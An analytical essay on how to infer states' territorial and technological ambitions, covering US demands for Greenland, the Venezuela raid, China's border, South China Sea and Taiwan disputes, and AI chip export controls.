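An open admission of ambition deserves more weight than a denial, and how much more depends on what the speaker loses by making it. The passage on the Western Hemisphere lost Washington goodwill among the governments it concerned, which would have more readily accepted a strategy that promised only friendship. It also pleased many of the president's supporters, which makes it somewhat weaker evidence. Statements in military orders or budget requests are stronger evidence still, because there is no foreign government to impress.

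Statements made during a negotiation are weaker evidence of what a state wants because, as Yoder explains, a state that is bargaining exaggerates its demands. The speaker usually softens an opening bid as a deadline approaches or drops it in return for something else. Trump has repeatedly used tariffs and threats to extract concessions from allies, so a large demand from him is more likely to be a bid than the same demand from a leader who rarely bargains this way. If he repeats the demand after the other side has offered what he said he needed, it is much less likely to be a bid. This test is especially important for American statements about Greenland.

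Some demands remain hard to classify even in hindsight. In June 1945 the Soviet Union told Turkey that it wanted two eastern provinces back and military bases on the Turkish Straits. Stalin may have been willing to drop the claim to the provinces in exchange for the bases, or he may have wanted both. Turkey rejected both demands, turned to the United States and joined NATO in 1952. The Soviet Union formally gave up its claim to the provinces in 1953, after Stalin's death.

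## Reading territorial claims, military posture and the use of force

Stalin's claim on Turkey is hard to classify partly because Soviet troops never crossed the border to enforce it. A claim is easier to interpret when the state also builds on the land, sends soldiers there or fights for it, since these take more commitment than a speech. But states also do these things because they fear attack, so analysts have to check whether each sign could be defensive.

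### Six signs and their innocent explanations

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What helps to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| A new or wider claim | An old grievance, or an opening bid | Whether the claim grows after a concession |
| Refusal of arbitration | Doubts about the court's authority or fairness | Whether the state offers another way to settle |
| Garrisons and construction on disputed land | Rivals are fortifying their positions too | Who started, and who built most |
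| Forces suited to seizing and holding land | Deterrence, disaster relief, defence of its own islands | Whether the equipment has much use in defence |
| Bases abroad | The host wanted protection | Whether the host can end the arrangement |
| Force against a state that posed no military threat | Rescue, law enforcement, counter-terrorism | Whether control outlasts the stated purpose |

Raw counts of these signs can mislead. The Congressional Research Service counted at least 128 American bases overseas in 2024, while China acknowledges one, in Djibouti, and uses a naval facility in Cambodia. Most of the American bases exist because the host wanted them, though some hosts later changed their minds. The Philippine senate refused to renew the American leases in 1991, and the US Navy left Subic Bay the next year. Cuba has wanted the Americans out of Guantánamo Bay for more than six decades but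 can't remove them, because the lease ends only if both sides agree or the Americans leave. Guantánamo is therefore better evidence that the United States wants control than a dozen bases in Germany would be.

Submarines and anti-ship missiles can keep an enemy away from a coast, but a state that wants to hold someone else's land needs landing ships, engineers and troops to police the population. The United States has had the world's largest fleet of landing ships since the Second World War, so owning such ships is weak evidence that a state seeks territory. A sudden increase in their number near one particular target is stronger evidence.

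### What the datasets record and miss

Political scientists keep records that can supply base rates for some of these signs. The Issue Correlates of War project, founded by Paul Hensel and Sara Mitchell, lists territorial claims since 1816. It counts a claim when officials of one state explicitly assert sovereignty over land that another state holds or claims. It also scores the value of the land and records each attempt to settle the dispute by talks, arbitration or force. A related dataset, Militarized Interstate Disputes, lists occasions when one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another, and records which side wanted to change the status quo.

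These lists work well for open military disputes but badly for a case like Greenland. A state that offers to buy land concedes that someone else owns it, so the offer may not count as a claim. A tariff threat isn't military, and a president who declines to rule out force has not explicitly threatened it. An analyst who relied on the two lists might therefore find almost nothing to record in the worst territorial dispute within NATO for decades.

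Other gaps affect China more. Fishing boats that take orders from the Chinese armed forces are hard to code as either civilian or military, and piling sand on a reef is not a use of force. The compilers also count Taiwan as a state from 1949, so Chinese threats against it appear as disputes between two countries. Beijing would reject that classification, and removing those disputes would make its record look more peaceful.

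The list of territorial claims ends in 2001 and the list of armed disputes ends in 2014, too early to cover the AI competition. Each dispute adds one to the total, whether it was over a seized trawler or a bombed city, although the coders do grade how far each side went.

Watching for claims can also miss the usual way states take land. The political scientist Dan Altman counted more than a hundred cases since 1918 in which a state seized land without asking, and only about a dozen in which it obtained land by openly threatening the owner. Most of the seizures were small. A government may therefore be taking land even if it says little, and one that announces what it wants, as Washington did over Greenland, is using a method that rarely works.

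### Greenland: the demand for ownership

Greenland governs itself within the Kingdom of Denmark, a NATO member. Donald Trump talked about buying it in his first term and cancelled a trip to Denmark in August 2019 when its prime minister dismissed the idea. In December 2024, shortly before he returned to office, he called American "ownership and control" of the island "an absolute necessity" for national security, as Fortune (2025) reported. Global Rift's *Greenland Said Yes to America. The Arctic Contest Is Just Beginning* (2026) cites a January 2025 poll in which 85 percent of Greenlanders opposed joining the United States. The demand then faded until Trump appointed Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, as his envoy in December 2025. Landry described the aim as "to make Greenland a part of the U.S.", according to Axios' *Trump's Greenland threats leave allies sweating* (2026).

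In January 2026 Trump declined to rule out military force over Greenland and said he would do something about the island "whether they like it or not". He cited security, since the island lies between North America, Russia and Europe, and argued that Denmark could not protect it from Russia or China.

This reason is less convincing because the United States already had most of what it needed. A 1951 treaty with Denmark let it set up bases in areas that both governments agreed on. During the Cold War it had about 50 military sites in Greenland, and by 2026 it had one, Pituffik Space Base in the north-west. Olesen, a Danish specialist quoted in Fortune (2026), said Denmark and Greenland had tended to treat American requests "with a lot of goodwill". The head of the US Northern Command later called them "very cooperative" about expansion under the existing agreement, according to The European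 Conservative's *U.S. Wants Three New Defense Areas in Greenland*. A state worried mainly about Russian submarines would probably have asked for more bases before it asked for the island.

One reply is that the 1951 treaty would last only as long as the North Atlantic Treaty and Greenland has a legal route to independence, so a future Greenlandic government could have left NATO and asked the Americans to go. Trump made a similar argument when he said ownership gives a country things it cannot get from "a lease or a treaty". But in the same interview, quoted in Oman Observer's *Why does Trump want to take over Greenland?*, he said ownership was "psychologically needed for success". That suggests a personal motive, which fits under domestic politics if it fits any of the five explanations.

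The tariff threat is the hardest step to explain by fear. In mid-January several European countries sent troops to Greenland at Denmark's request. On 17 January Trump announced a 10 percent tariff on eight European countries, including Denmark, Germany and Britain, to begin in February. OPB's *Trump says 8 EU countries to be charged 10% tariff* (2026) reports that the rate would rise to 25 percent in June unless there was a deal for "the Complete and Total purchase of Greenland". Trump had complained that the island was poorly defended, yet he was punishing allies for sending soldiers there. He had some reason to take offence, since the Europeans were partly trying to deter the United States, but a government that only wanted Greenland safe from Russia should have welcomed the troops.

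Four days later, Trump met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, at Davos in Switzerland. He withdrew the tariffs and the threat to seize the island, and announced a "framework" for a deal without giving details, according to AFP's *What we know about Trump's Greenland 'framework' deal* (2026). The demands then shrank in stages. Within days he said the United States would get sovereignty over the land under its bases, The Jerusalem Post reported. Britain has a similar arrangement in Cyprus, where it kept about 3 percent of the island when Cyprus became independent. American negotiators also wanted to remove a duty to consult Denmark and Greenland before making significant changes to US forces there, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks Carte Blanche for Military Presence in Greenland* (2026).

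The demand for ownership may have been only an opening bid. Suppose a leader who habitually opens negotiations with high demands would make this one 25 percent of the time without wanting the land. If an expansionist state would make it 50 percent of the time, as assumed earlier, the likelihood ratio is 2. The demand would then raise the chance of expansion from 20 percent to 33 percent, compared with 71 percent when an ordinary government makes it.

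Trump kept insisting on owning Greenland after Denmark had said it would consider a larger American presence there, which suggests that he wanted more than bases. Yet he quickly dropped the demand once it became politically difficult. RUSI's *Not for Sale* cites polls in which 4 percent of Americans supported taking Greenland by force and 73 percent disapproved of the efforts to acquire it, and senators of both parties objected. An opportunistic state that wanted the land and a state that was bluffing would both back down in the face of such opposition, but they would act differently the next time resistance looked weak.

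### Greenland: what "permanent control" means in the text

Trump announced the Greenland agreement on 18 September 2026 and signed it in New York four days later with the Danish and Greenlandic prime ministers, Mette Frederiksen and Jens-Frederik Nielsen. He said it gave the United States "permanent control" over Greenland's security (Ruthven and Massoud, 2026, *Trump announces agreement giving US 'permanent control' over Greenland security*). Denmark and Greenland replied that it would not compromise Greenland's sovereignty. Each side was also addressing voters at home, so the agreement's text is better evidence than either side's description of it.

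In the preamble to the *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, published by the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the parties reaffirm "the sovereignty and territorial integrity of the Kingdom of Denmark" and recognise the Greenlanders as a people with the right to self-determination. The agreement transfers no land, not even the land under the bases.

The operative articles favour Washington more. Hinderaker (2026), in *Terms of the Greenland Deal*, reprints a comparison with the 1951 treaty by the commentator Arnaud Bertrand, who thinks Trump described the deal more honestly than the Danes did. The main differences are these:

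| | 1951 treaty, as later amended | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Bases** | Only in areas that both governments agree on | Pituffik may grow; new areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig; a procedure for adding more |
| **Movement** | Free movement between bases, under rules issued by the Danish authority | Free movement as a right, with undersea access added |
| **Other countries' forces** | No equivalent clause | No non-NATO forces unless all three governments agree |
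| **Foreign investors** | No equivalent clause | Most investors from outside NATO, its partners and the EU barred from control of sensitive sectors unless the parties agree |
| **Duration** | As long as the North Atlantic Treaty | No end date; an independent Greenland would inherit the obligations and stay in NATO |

Denmark could still stall a new American base, though it would find it awkward to object to having one at all. Bertrand argues that Denmark gave up its say over whether new bases are built, because the United States "may establish additional defense areas" and the parties then settle only "implementation details". That reading is possible but too confident. The details include the location, size and purpose of the base, and the parties must agree on them. If they haven't agreed within 90 days, the matter goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers, and the article provides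 no way to overrule a minister who refuses.

"Permanent" is therefore accurate, since no party can leave or change the terms alone. "Control" is only partly accurate. The United States can keep others out, but it can't govern Greenland, tax it or decide its constitutional future, apart from the condition that Greenland stay in NATO. Denmark and Greenland hold the same veto over foreign forces. Denmark was already wary of Chinese investors, and in 2018 it helped finance Greenland's new airports after American officials worried that a Chinese company would build them.

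The United States gained no territory, but it did gain more power to set rules. An investor from Shanghai or Mumbai who wants to control a Greenlandic mine now needs American consent. A state seeking only security would also want this rule, so far as it concerns military bases. The United States had announced this kind of rule for the whole hemisphere in its 2025 National Security Strategy.

Analysts disagree about how much this adds, and Inquisitr's *Denmark's parliament backs US-Greenland security pact 109-0* (2026) reports both views. Some experts whom Reuters consulted thought that it gave American forces little new access, and the National Security Archive's *Technical Schedule* shows that Narsarsuaq was listed as an American defence area in 1951. Mikkel Vedby Rasmussen of the University of Copenhagen disagreed, telling Reuters that "this is not an end, but rather a beginning", and expected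 Washington to seek more influence over Greenland's resources. If the sceptics are right, nearly a year of threats secured mostly permanence and the two vetoes, which a government interested in lasting influence would value.

Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions, according to B.T.'s *Grønlands parlament stemmer ja til USA-aftale* (2026). Denmark's parliament approved it on 19 November by 109 votes to none. The US Senate did not have to vote. According to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026), the agreement enters into force once Denmark and Greenland formally notify Washington in a diplomatic note. The votes followed a threat of annexation, and Nielsen said he hoped the decision would bring people calm and a sense of security. The absence of opposing votes therefore shows mainly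 that the two parliaments preferred the agreement to further pressure, not that they were happy with it.

### Venezuela

On 3 January 2026, American forces struck Venezuela, captured President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, and flew them to New York. Trump renewed his demand for Greenland in an interview published the next day (Thorsson, 2026, *Trump repeats call for Greenland annexation, declines to rule out force*). Venezuela could not have attacked the United States with conventional forces, so the strike is a clear case of force against a country that posed no military threat.

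The administration presented the raid as law enforcement. American prosecutors had charged Maduro with drug offences in 2020. The United States had set a precedent in 1989, when it invaded Panama and seized its ruler, Manuel Noriega, on drug charges. Reading that invasion as the start of a conquest would have been a mistake, because the United States withdrew most of the invasion force within weeks and handed over the Panama Canal on schedule in 1999.

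But the drugs explanation has weaknesses. A month before the raid, Trump had pardoned Juan Orlando Hernández, a former president of Honduras whom an American court had convicted of cocaine trafficking. A government willing to go to war over cocaine would be unlikely to pardon him. Trump also broadened the stated purpose after Maduro's capture, saying the United States would "run" Venezuela for a time. On 9 January, while the threat of a blockade remained, he held a White House event about having American companies exploit Venezuela's oil. The New York Times' *Trump Threatens to Take Greenland ‘the Hard Way’* (2026) described him as believing that the United States must dominate important neighbours because otherwise rivals might.

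That last argument mixes fear and ambition, perhaps inseparably. European governments gave the same reason for taking colonies in the nineteenth century. The argument has no natural limit, because a rival might one day want almost any country.

The United States didn't annex any Venezuelan land. It left much of the old government in place under Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, and the US defence secretary visited her in the presidential palace in November. This is less than a state seeking territory would have done, but more than law enforcement would have required. The best explanation is that the administration wanted a say over Venezuela's oil and foreign ties, which means it sought dominance rather than territory. The raid is stronger evidence than the strategy document because soldiers risked their lives to carry it out.

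Some of Trump's conduct afterwards resembles a pattern in which claims grow after each gain. He warned Colombia and pressed for Greenland, and Euronews (2026) quotes him saying that his own morality was "the only thing that can stop me". But two weeks later, allied resistance stopped him over Greenland. The administration used force against a weak target without allies and backed down when the target had them.

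### China's land borders

China has been more willing to compromise over its land borders than its reputation suggests. It has settled its borders with all of its 14 land neighbours except India and Bhutan. The political scientist Taylor Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes involving China after 1949 and found that it had offered compromises in 17, usually accepting less than half of the disputed land. In its settlement with Tajikistan, a very weak neighbour, it took about 4 percent of what it had claimed.

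An expansionist state would be expected to take more land from Tajikistan than China did. Fravel argues that Chinese leaders tended to compromise on territory when they faced revolts in places such as Tibet and Xinjiang and wanted neighbours to stop helping the rebels. The settlements therefore show that the leaders valued control at home more than extra land, which is some evidence of limited aims, but they don't show what the leaders would do if they felt secure at home.

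Bhutan is an exception to the view that China's territorial claims are unchanging. It has fewer than a million people and cannot retaliate, and China has built villages on land that Bhutan claims. In 2020 China also objected to international funding for a wildlife sanctuary in eastern Bhutan, saying the area was disputed. Bhutan protested because China had not mentioned the area in decades of border talks. The land is small and almost worthless, and China may be using the claim to bargain for a plateau further west that matters to its position against India. Even so, it is a new claim against a weak neighbour.

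The Indian border is harder to interpret because both armies build roads and posts along a line they have never agreed on. In June 2020, soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley, killing 20 Indians and at least four Chinese. Chinese troops had moved forward at several points that spring. India had completed a strategic road nearby and changed the legal status of the region the year before. A defensive state might have reacted as China did, though perhaps not at so many places at once. In October 2024, the two governments agreed to resume patrols at the last points of friction. China did not try to seize the much larger area in the east that it also claims.

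### The South China Sea

China's claim at sea follows a dashed line that the Nationalist government drew on maps in the 1940s, before the Communists took power. The line surrounds most of the South China Sea. In 2013 the Philippines took the matter to arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China refused to take part, and in July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis to claim historic rights to resources inside the line. The tribunal did not decide who owns the islands, which the convention does not cover.

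China called the ruling null and void. The United States responded similarly in the 1980s, when Nicaragua sued it at the International Court of Justice for mining its harbours and arming rebels. The United States withdrew from the case and then rejected the judgment. Great powers often refuse courts when they expect to lose, whatever their wider aims, so China's refusal is only weak evidence that it seeks territory or dominance, with a likelihood ratio not far above one. China prefers direct talks with each claimant, which are a real way to settle disputes but favour the larger party.

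China's behaviour at sea is better evidence. Between 2013 and 2016 it turned seven reefs in the Spratly Islands into about 13 square kilometres of land, with three long runways. Vietnam, Malaysia, the Philippines and Taiwan already had outposts there, and China presented its construction as catching up, but it went on to build far more than any of them. Vietnam has since followed, and by 2025 it had created more than half as much artificial land as China. Construction is normal among claimants in these waters, but China has built on a larger scale and faster than the others.

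In its clashes with the Philippines, China has similarly applied pressure short of war. It has controlled access to Scarborough Shoal since a standoff in 2012. In June 2024 Chinese coast guards with knives and axes boarded Philippine boats supplying the marines at Second Thomas Shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. The following month the two governments reached a temporary arrangement for supply trips. In August 2025 a Chinese warship and a Chinese coast guard ship collided near Scarborough while chasing a Philippine vessel.

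Incidents like these carry little risk of war, and the Philippines has an American defence treaty that China has been careful not to trigger. An opportunistic state would choose such methods, but so might a state that sincerely believed it was policing its own waters, as Chinese officials probably do. The dispute over motive matters less than it seems to, because the fishermen lose their livelihood in either case and China shows no sign of accepting the tribunal's limits. It remains uncertain whether China would stop at the dashed line, though so far it has not used force to take land outside its published claims.

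### Whether Taiwan is expansion or an old claim

The Qing dynasty ruled Taiwan from 1683 until it ceded the island to Japan in 1895. In 1943 the wartime Allies declared that Taiwan should return to the Republic of China, whose government retreated there in 1949 after losing a civil war that no peace treaty ended. Most countries do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and for decades its own rulers insisted that there was only one China. This history can be read to mean that Beijing wants to finish an old conflict rather than expand. When American intelligence agencies discussed the subject in March 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that Taiwan was China's "internal affair", according to The Standard's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report* (2026).

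However, the People's Republic has never governed Taiwan. Taiwan has its own army and currency, and has elected its own leaders since the 1990s. In surveys, fewer than one in ten of its people want unification. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is also less continuous than the government now teaches. In 1936, Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that the Communists would help Taiwan in its struggle for independence from Japan.

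Both sides are partly right, and they are answering different questions. Beijing has a territorial ambition in Taiwan, whether or not its claim is valid, because it does not govern the island now. The age of the claim is relevant to what China would do next. If Chinese leaders want Taiwan because they think taking it would finish the civil war, we could infer little from that about their plans for Luzon or Okinawa. If they want it as a gateway to the Pacific, they might go on to seek more territory, and a navy based on Taiwan's east coast would make that easier.

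The same test counts against the United States over Greenland. It has no old claim there, and when it bought the Danish West Indies in 1916, it formally declared that it would not object to Denmark extending its interests to the whole of Greenland. A demand that contradicts an earlier recognition is better evidence of new ambition than one that repeats an inherited grievance. However, the United States dropped its demand within weeks of threatening force, while China has kept up its threat for more than 70 years.

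### Taiwan: preparation and intent

China's preparations have become more specific since 2019, when its shipyards did not seem to be getting ready for a major landing. In early 2025, photographs showed new barges with road bridges more than 100 metres long and legs that stand on the seabed. Several joined end to end can form a pier, letting trucks and tanks drive ashore without a harbour. Such barges would be of some use after an earthquake but of almost none in defending the Chinese coast. Building them is evidence that a state wants the option of invading, though it may want that option mainly to make its threats believable.

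The Pentagon said late in 2025 that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027 and was refining options to take it by "brute force" if needed. ODNI's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), published on 18 March, says Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline, as quoted in Taipei Times (2026). The intelligence agencies think Beijing prefers to get the island without force if it can.

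The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) describes the US statement as appearing to walk back the Pentagon's projection. Both can be true, since the projection is mainly about what China's forces will be able to do and the later statement is about what its leaders have decided. Many people had earlier confused the two when William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi Jinping had told the armed forces to be ready by 2027. They took this as a date for an invasion, although Burns had added that being ready was not the same as having decided to invade.

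The newer judgment also warrants caution. The published version doesn't explain how the agencies reached it, and it appeared when Trump was taking a softer tone towards Beijing and planning a summit with Xi. The Pentagon has budgets to defend. The agencies and the Pentagon have better information than outsiders, but their audiences may also influence what they publish.

Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) quotes what may be the assessment's most useful sentence, which says Chinese officials recognise that a landing would be "extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure". If so, their restraint reflects the difficulty and risk of an invasion and is hardly any evidence of whether they want one. A change in the balance, such as an American force tied down elsewhere or a breakthrough in Chinese weapons, could alter their decision without any change in their aims. The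 assessment of intent is therefore reliable for a year or two at most.

### Whether AI is part of the motive

The connection between these disputes and AI is mostly weaker than commentators often suggest. Greenland has large deposits of rare earths, metals used in magnets, batteries and electronics, and China dominates the supply. American politicians have mentioned these deposits, and Vice President JD Vance spoke of the island's "incredible natural resources". But Greenland has few roads and ports, and mining there may not be profitable. Most of the demand for rare earths comes from cars, wind turbines and other machines, so even a successful mine would mainly supply uses other than AI.

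The agreement's list of purposes does not include mining rights for the United States. It does list resource extraction and critical infrastructure as sensitive sectors, which lets Washington keep Chinese companies out of Greenland's mines, and perhaps out of a large data centre if anyone builds one there. Investors like the island's cold climate and hydroelectric potential. If computing sites had been a main aim, the negotiators would probably have asked for land or electricity, but the preamble instead covers missile defence, NATO, and hunting and fishing.

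Missile defence may be the closer link. The agreement provides for part of Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, to operate from Greenland. Washington regards the shield as protection, but a planner in Moscow or Beijing who fears that AI could one day make it nearly perfect would see the Greenland radars as a step towards disarming Russia or China. This security dilemma would exist even if no American official had AI in mind.

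AI is a poor explanation for the Venezuela case, because data centers run on electricity and the United States gets less than 1 percent of its electricity from oil, Venezuela's main export. There is also no sign that AI plays a part in the disputes over Himalayan ridges and Philippine fishing grounds.

Taiwan is different because it makes most of the world's most advanced chips. But Beijing had already been threatening the island for nearly four decades when TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, was founded in 1987, so the chip factories can't be the origin of its claim. Chips could affect when China acts on that claim, in either direction. If China is cut off from Taiwanese chips, it has less to lose from a war that would stop the factories, but America's dependence on those chips gives it more reason to fight.

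## Reading control over chips, minerals and supply chains

A war over Taiwan would cut much of the world off from advanced chips. A government can cut off a single rival with a licensing rule, without taking land or killing anyone, so lists of territorial claims and armed disputes leave such rules out. The United States and China have both used them in their contest over AI, and each calls its own rules defensive.

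### How a chokepoint becomes power

The standard account comes from two political scientists, Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*. They start from the way networks grow. A bank that joins a payments network wants to reach as many other banks as possible, so it picks the network that most banks already use. After enough such choices, a few hubs carry most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can then exploit it in two ways:

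- **The panopticon effect.** The state watches what flows through the hub. After the attacks of September 2001, US Treasury officials obtained records from SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messages direct most international payments, to trace terrorists' money.
- **The chokepoint effect.** The state cuts others off. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure, and Iran struggled to collect payment for its oil.

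The state also needs laws that let its officials give orders to whoever runs the hub. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the result as a bargaining advantage. A government can use that advantage to seek anything from its own safety to a neighbour's obedience, so holding a chokepoint is poor evidence of its aims. Restraint in using one isn't very reassuring either, because each use pushes customers to look for another supplier, and a state that wanted lasting power would save the threat for important occasions.

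The Chinese and US governments can monitor supply chains as well as cut them off. Buyers of Chinese rare earths have to explain what they make and for whom, and European manufacturers complained in 2025 that this exposed their trade secrets. In August 2026 the US State Department invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama and combine manifests, customs declarations and shipping records. It could catch smuggled chips, but it might also give Washington a detailed view of other countries' trade. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had won the contract.

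### Who holds the chokepoints

Making an AI chip starts with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuits on silicon. Chip factories use these machines to make processors, and other companies supply the fast memory that sits beside them. Designers such as Nvidia sell the finished accelerators, which train and run AI models. Cloud companies buy them in bulk and rent out the computing power. Machinery throughout the supply chain contains rare earths.

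In the table, the rare-earth share comes from Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The other shares are rounded estimates for 2025.

| Stage | Main holders | Share of world supply | Governments that can restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography | ASML | All | Netherlands, United States |
| Most advanced chip fabrication | TSMC | About 90% | Taiwan, United States |
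| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all | South Korea, United States |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia | About 80% of sales | United States |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Just over 60% of spending | United States |
| Rare-earth refining | Chinese companies | More than 90% | China |

The United States appears in five rows although it leads in only two of these industries. ASML's machines contain American parts, and TSMC's factories use American tools and software. Washington claims the right, under the foreign direct product rule, to require licenses for goods made abroad with American technology. American power over the chain therefore depends partly on other governments and companies continuing to accept that claim.

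AI models can be a chokepoint too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The department lifted the restriction on 30 June after a security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The quick reversal suggests that security was the real motive. But foreign customers, including those in allied countries, learned that Washington could switch off a product they were paying for.

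### Tests for the motive

Past trade measures show what each motive looks like when it is fairly pure.

- **Security.** The measure is narrow, concerns military use, and ends when the threat does. From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted sales of military technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. They dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.
- **Market.** The government gives way if it gets enough money or sales. In the 1980s Washington punished Japan with tariffs in a dispute over chips, and it wanted foreign companies to have a fifth of the Japanese market. The dispute faded in the 1990s once they had it.
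- **Control.** The government extends the measure to third countries, demands political concessions unrelated to the goods, or tries to keep others permanently behind. In 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands because of their support for Israel.

These tests can mislead. A ban on selling chips to China would fail if a dealer in Singapore could resell them there, so even a measure meant only for security has to apply in third countries. The measure looks more like control when it restricts goods the third country made itself or limits whom that country may serve. In AI, it is also hard to tell when the threat has ended, because nobody can say at what point a rival's computing power stops being dangerous. It is easier to check whether the government has named any condition for lifting the measure.

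### American chip controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department said the reason was that China used such chips for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. The controls covered every buyer in China, including civilian ones, and American officials defended this by pointing to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which companies share technology with the armed forces. Some evidence supports their argument. In November 2026 journalists asked the Chinese foreign ministry about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has long done military research, had bought several Nvidia H200 chips. The ministry's spokeswoman replied that she was not aware of the situation, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national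 security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

Other statements went beyond military use. Three weeks before the first controls, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States could no longer settle for a lead of a couple of generations in certain technologies, including advanced chips, and needed as large a lead as possible. A policy with that aim has no clear stopping point, since a lead can always be larger.

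The clearest attempt to control third countries came in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted all countries into licensing tiers and limited how many chips most of them could buy. After companies and allies protested, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. This is some evidence against a fixed plan to ration the world's computing power, but officials may also have thought that selling chips would bring more influence than rationing them.

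In November 2026 the government formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule and replaced it with a narrower rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) analyses. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in foreign data centres. Under the new rule, anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere needs a licence if the centre provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more computing power than roughly 750 H200 chips. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

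The Commerce Department said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction" and of interfering in normal trade between China and other countries.

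Most of the rule fits the department's description, because a ban on buying chips achieves little if anyone can rent them. The exemption for American-owned companies fits it less well. Companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips, but qualifying American-owned companies there do not. There is a reasonable security argument for this, since Washington can punish an American company more easily. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over Malaysian ones and keeps more of the world's computing power with companies that American officials can give orders to.

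Trump then complicated the security case by suggesting that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. A government that delays a security measure to protect a trade truce either thinks the danger is modest or values the measure partly as leverage.

### One rule read three ways

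In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began to review sales of the H200 chip to China case by case. Until then, its default was to refuse them. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions for approval, and each of the three motives explains some of them.

The rule still has some features of *a security measure*. It excludes Nvidia's better chips and prohibited military users, and it requires exporters to have the chips tested in the United States and buyers to screen anyone who uses them remotely. But the H200 was as useful to an army in January as it had been in December. An official could reply that American companies had moved on to newer chips, so China would gain less from the H200.

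The rule can be read as a *market measure*. It gave Nvidia access to a huge market, and Trump had announced in December that the government would take 25 percent of the proceeds. If officials will allow the sales for a fee, they probably don't consider them a grave danger. However, the rule also gives American customers priority and limits how many chips a company may sell to China, which a government interested only in revenue would not do.

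The rule can be read as a bid for control because it lets China buy enough chips to remain a customer but not enough to catch up. A company's sales of any chip to China cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. The bureau wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States in a way that harmed national security. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said of an earlier Nvidia chip that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

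The cap is the best evidence for choosing between these readings. Officials who feared a particular military use would more likely set a fixed number of chips. This limit rises whenever Americans buy more, so it restricts China's chips relative to America's but lets the absolute danger grow. That fits an effort to stay ahead better than either of the other motives in its simple form. The best objection is that military power is relative, so a frightened state would also want to preserve the ratio. This is a serious objection, but it implies that China could never become safe enough for the United States to lift the cap.

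### Exports and the Pax Silica group

Washington also tries to win foreign customers for American AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which promotes complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications and offers government help with financing. The order's stated aims were to extend American leadership and to make other countries less dependent on AI from adversaries.

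The programme is mainly a market measure as long as buyers can leave, and their contracts will show whether they can. A Kenyan ministry that buys an American package and can later add Chinese servers is an ordinary customer. If the contract forbids the servers, or the ministry loses software updates as punishment for adding them, the sale has become a means of control. In the United Arab Emirates, the AI company G42 agreed to a similar restriction, removing Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Security concerns explain that condition fairly well, since American officials feared that technology would leak to China.

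Pax Silica, a group the State Department launched in December 2025, tries to secure the whole supply chain from minerals to data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts seven signatories at the launch and 25 by August 2026. Chinese commentators called the group an attempt to shut China out, and Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* likewise says it aims to draw a political and material perimeter.

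The group's founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration* (2025), names no rival. Members promise to reduce "excessive dependencies", act against dumping, and cooperate in protecting sensitive technology. The text imposes no binding duties or penalties, so on its own it is weak evidence of control. Members also have their own reasons for taking part. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) cites resilient supply chains and new business for European companies. Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed the group, presented India's entry in February as a refusal of "weaponised dependency".

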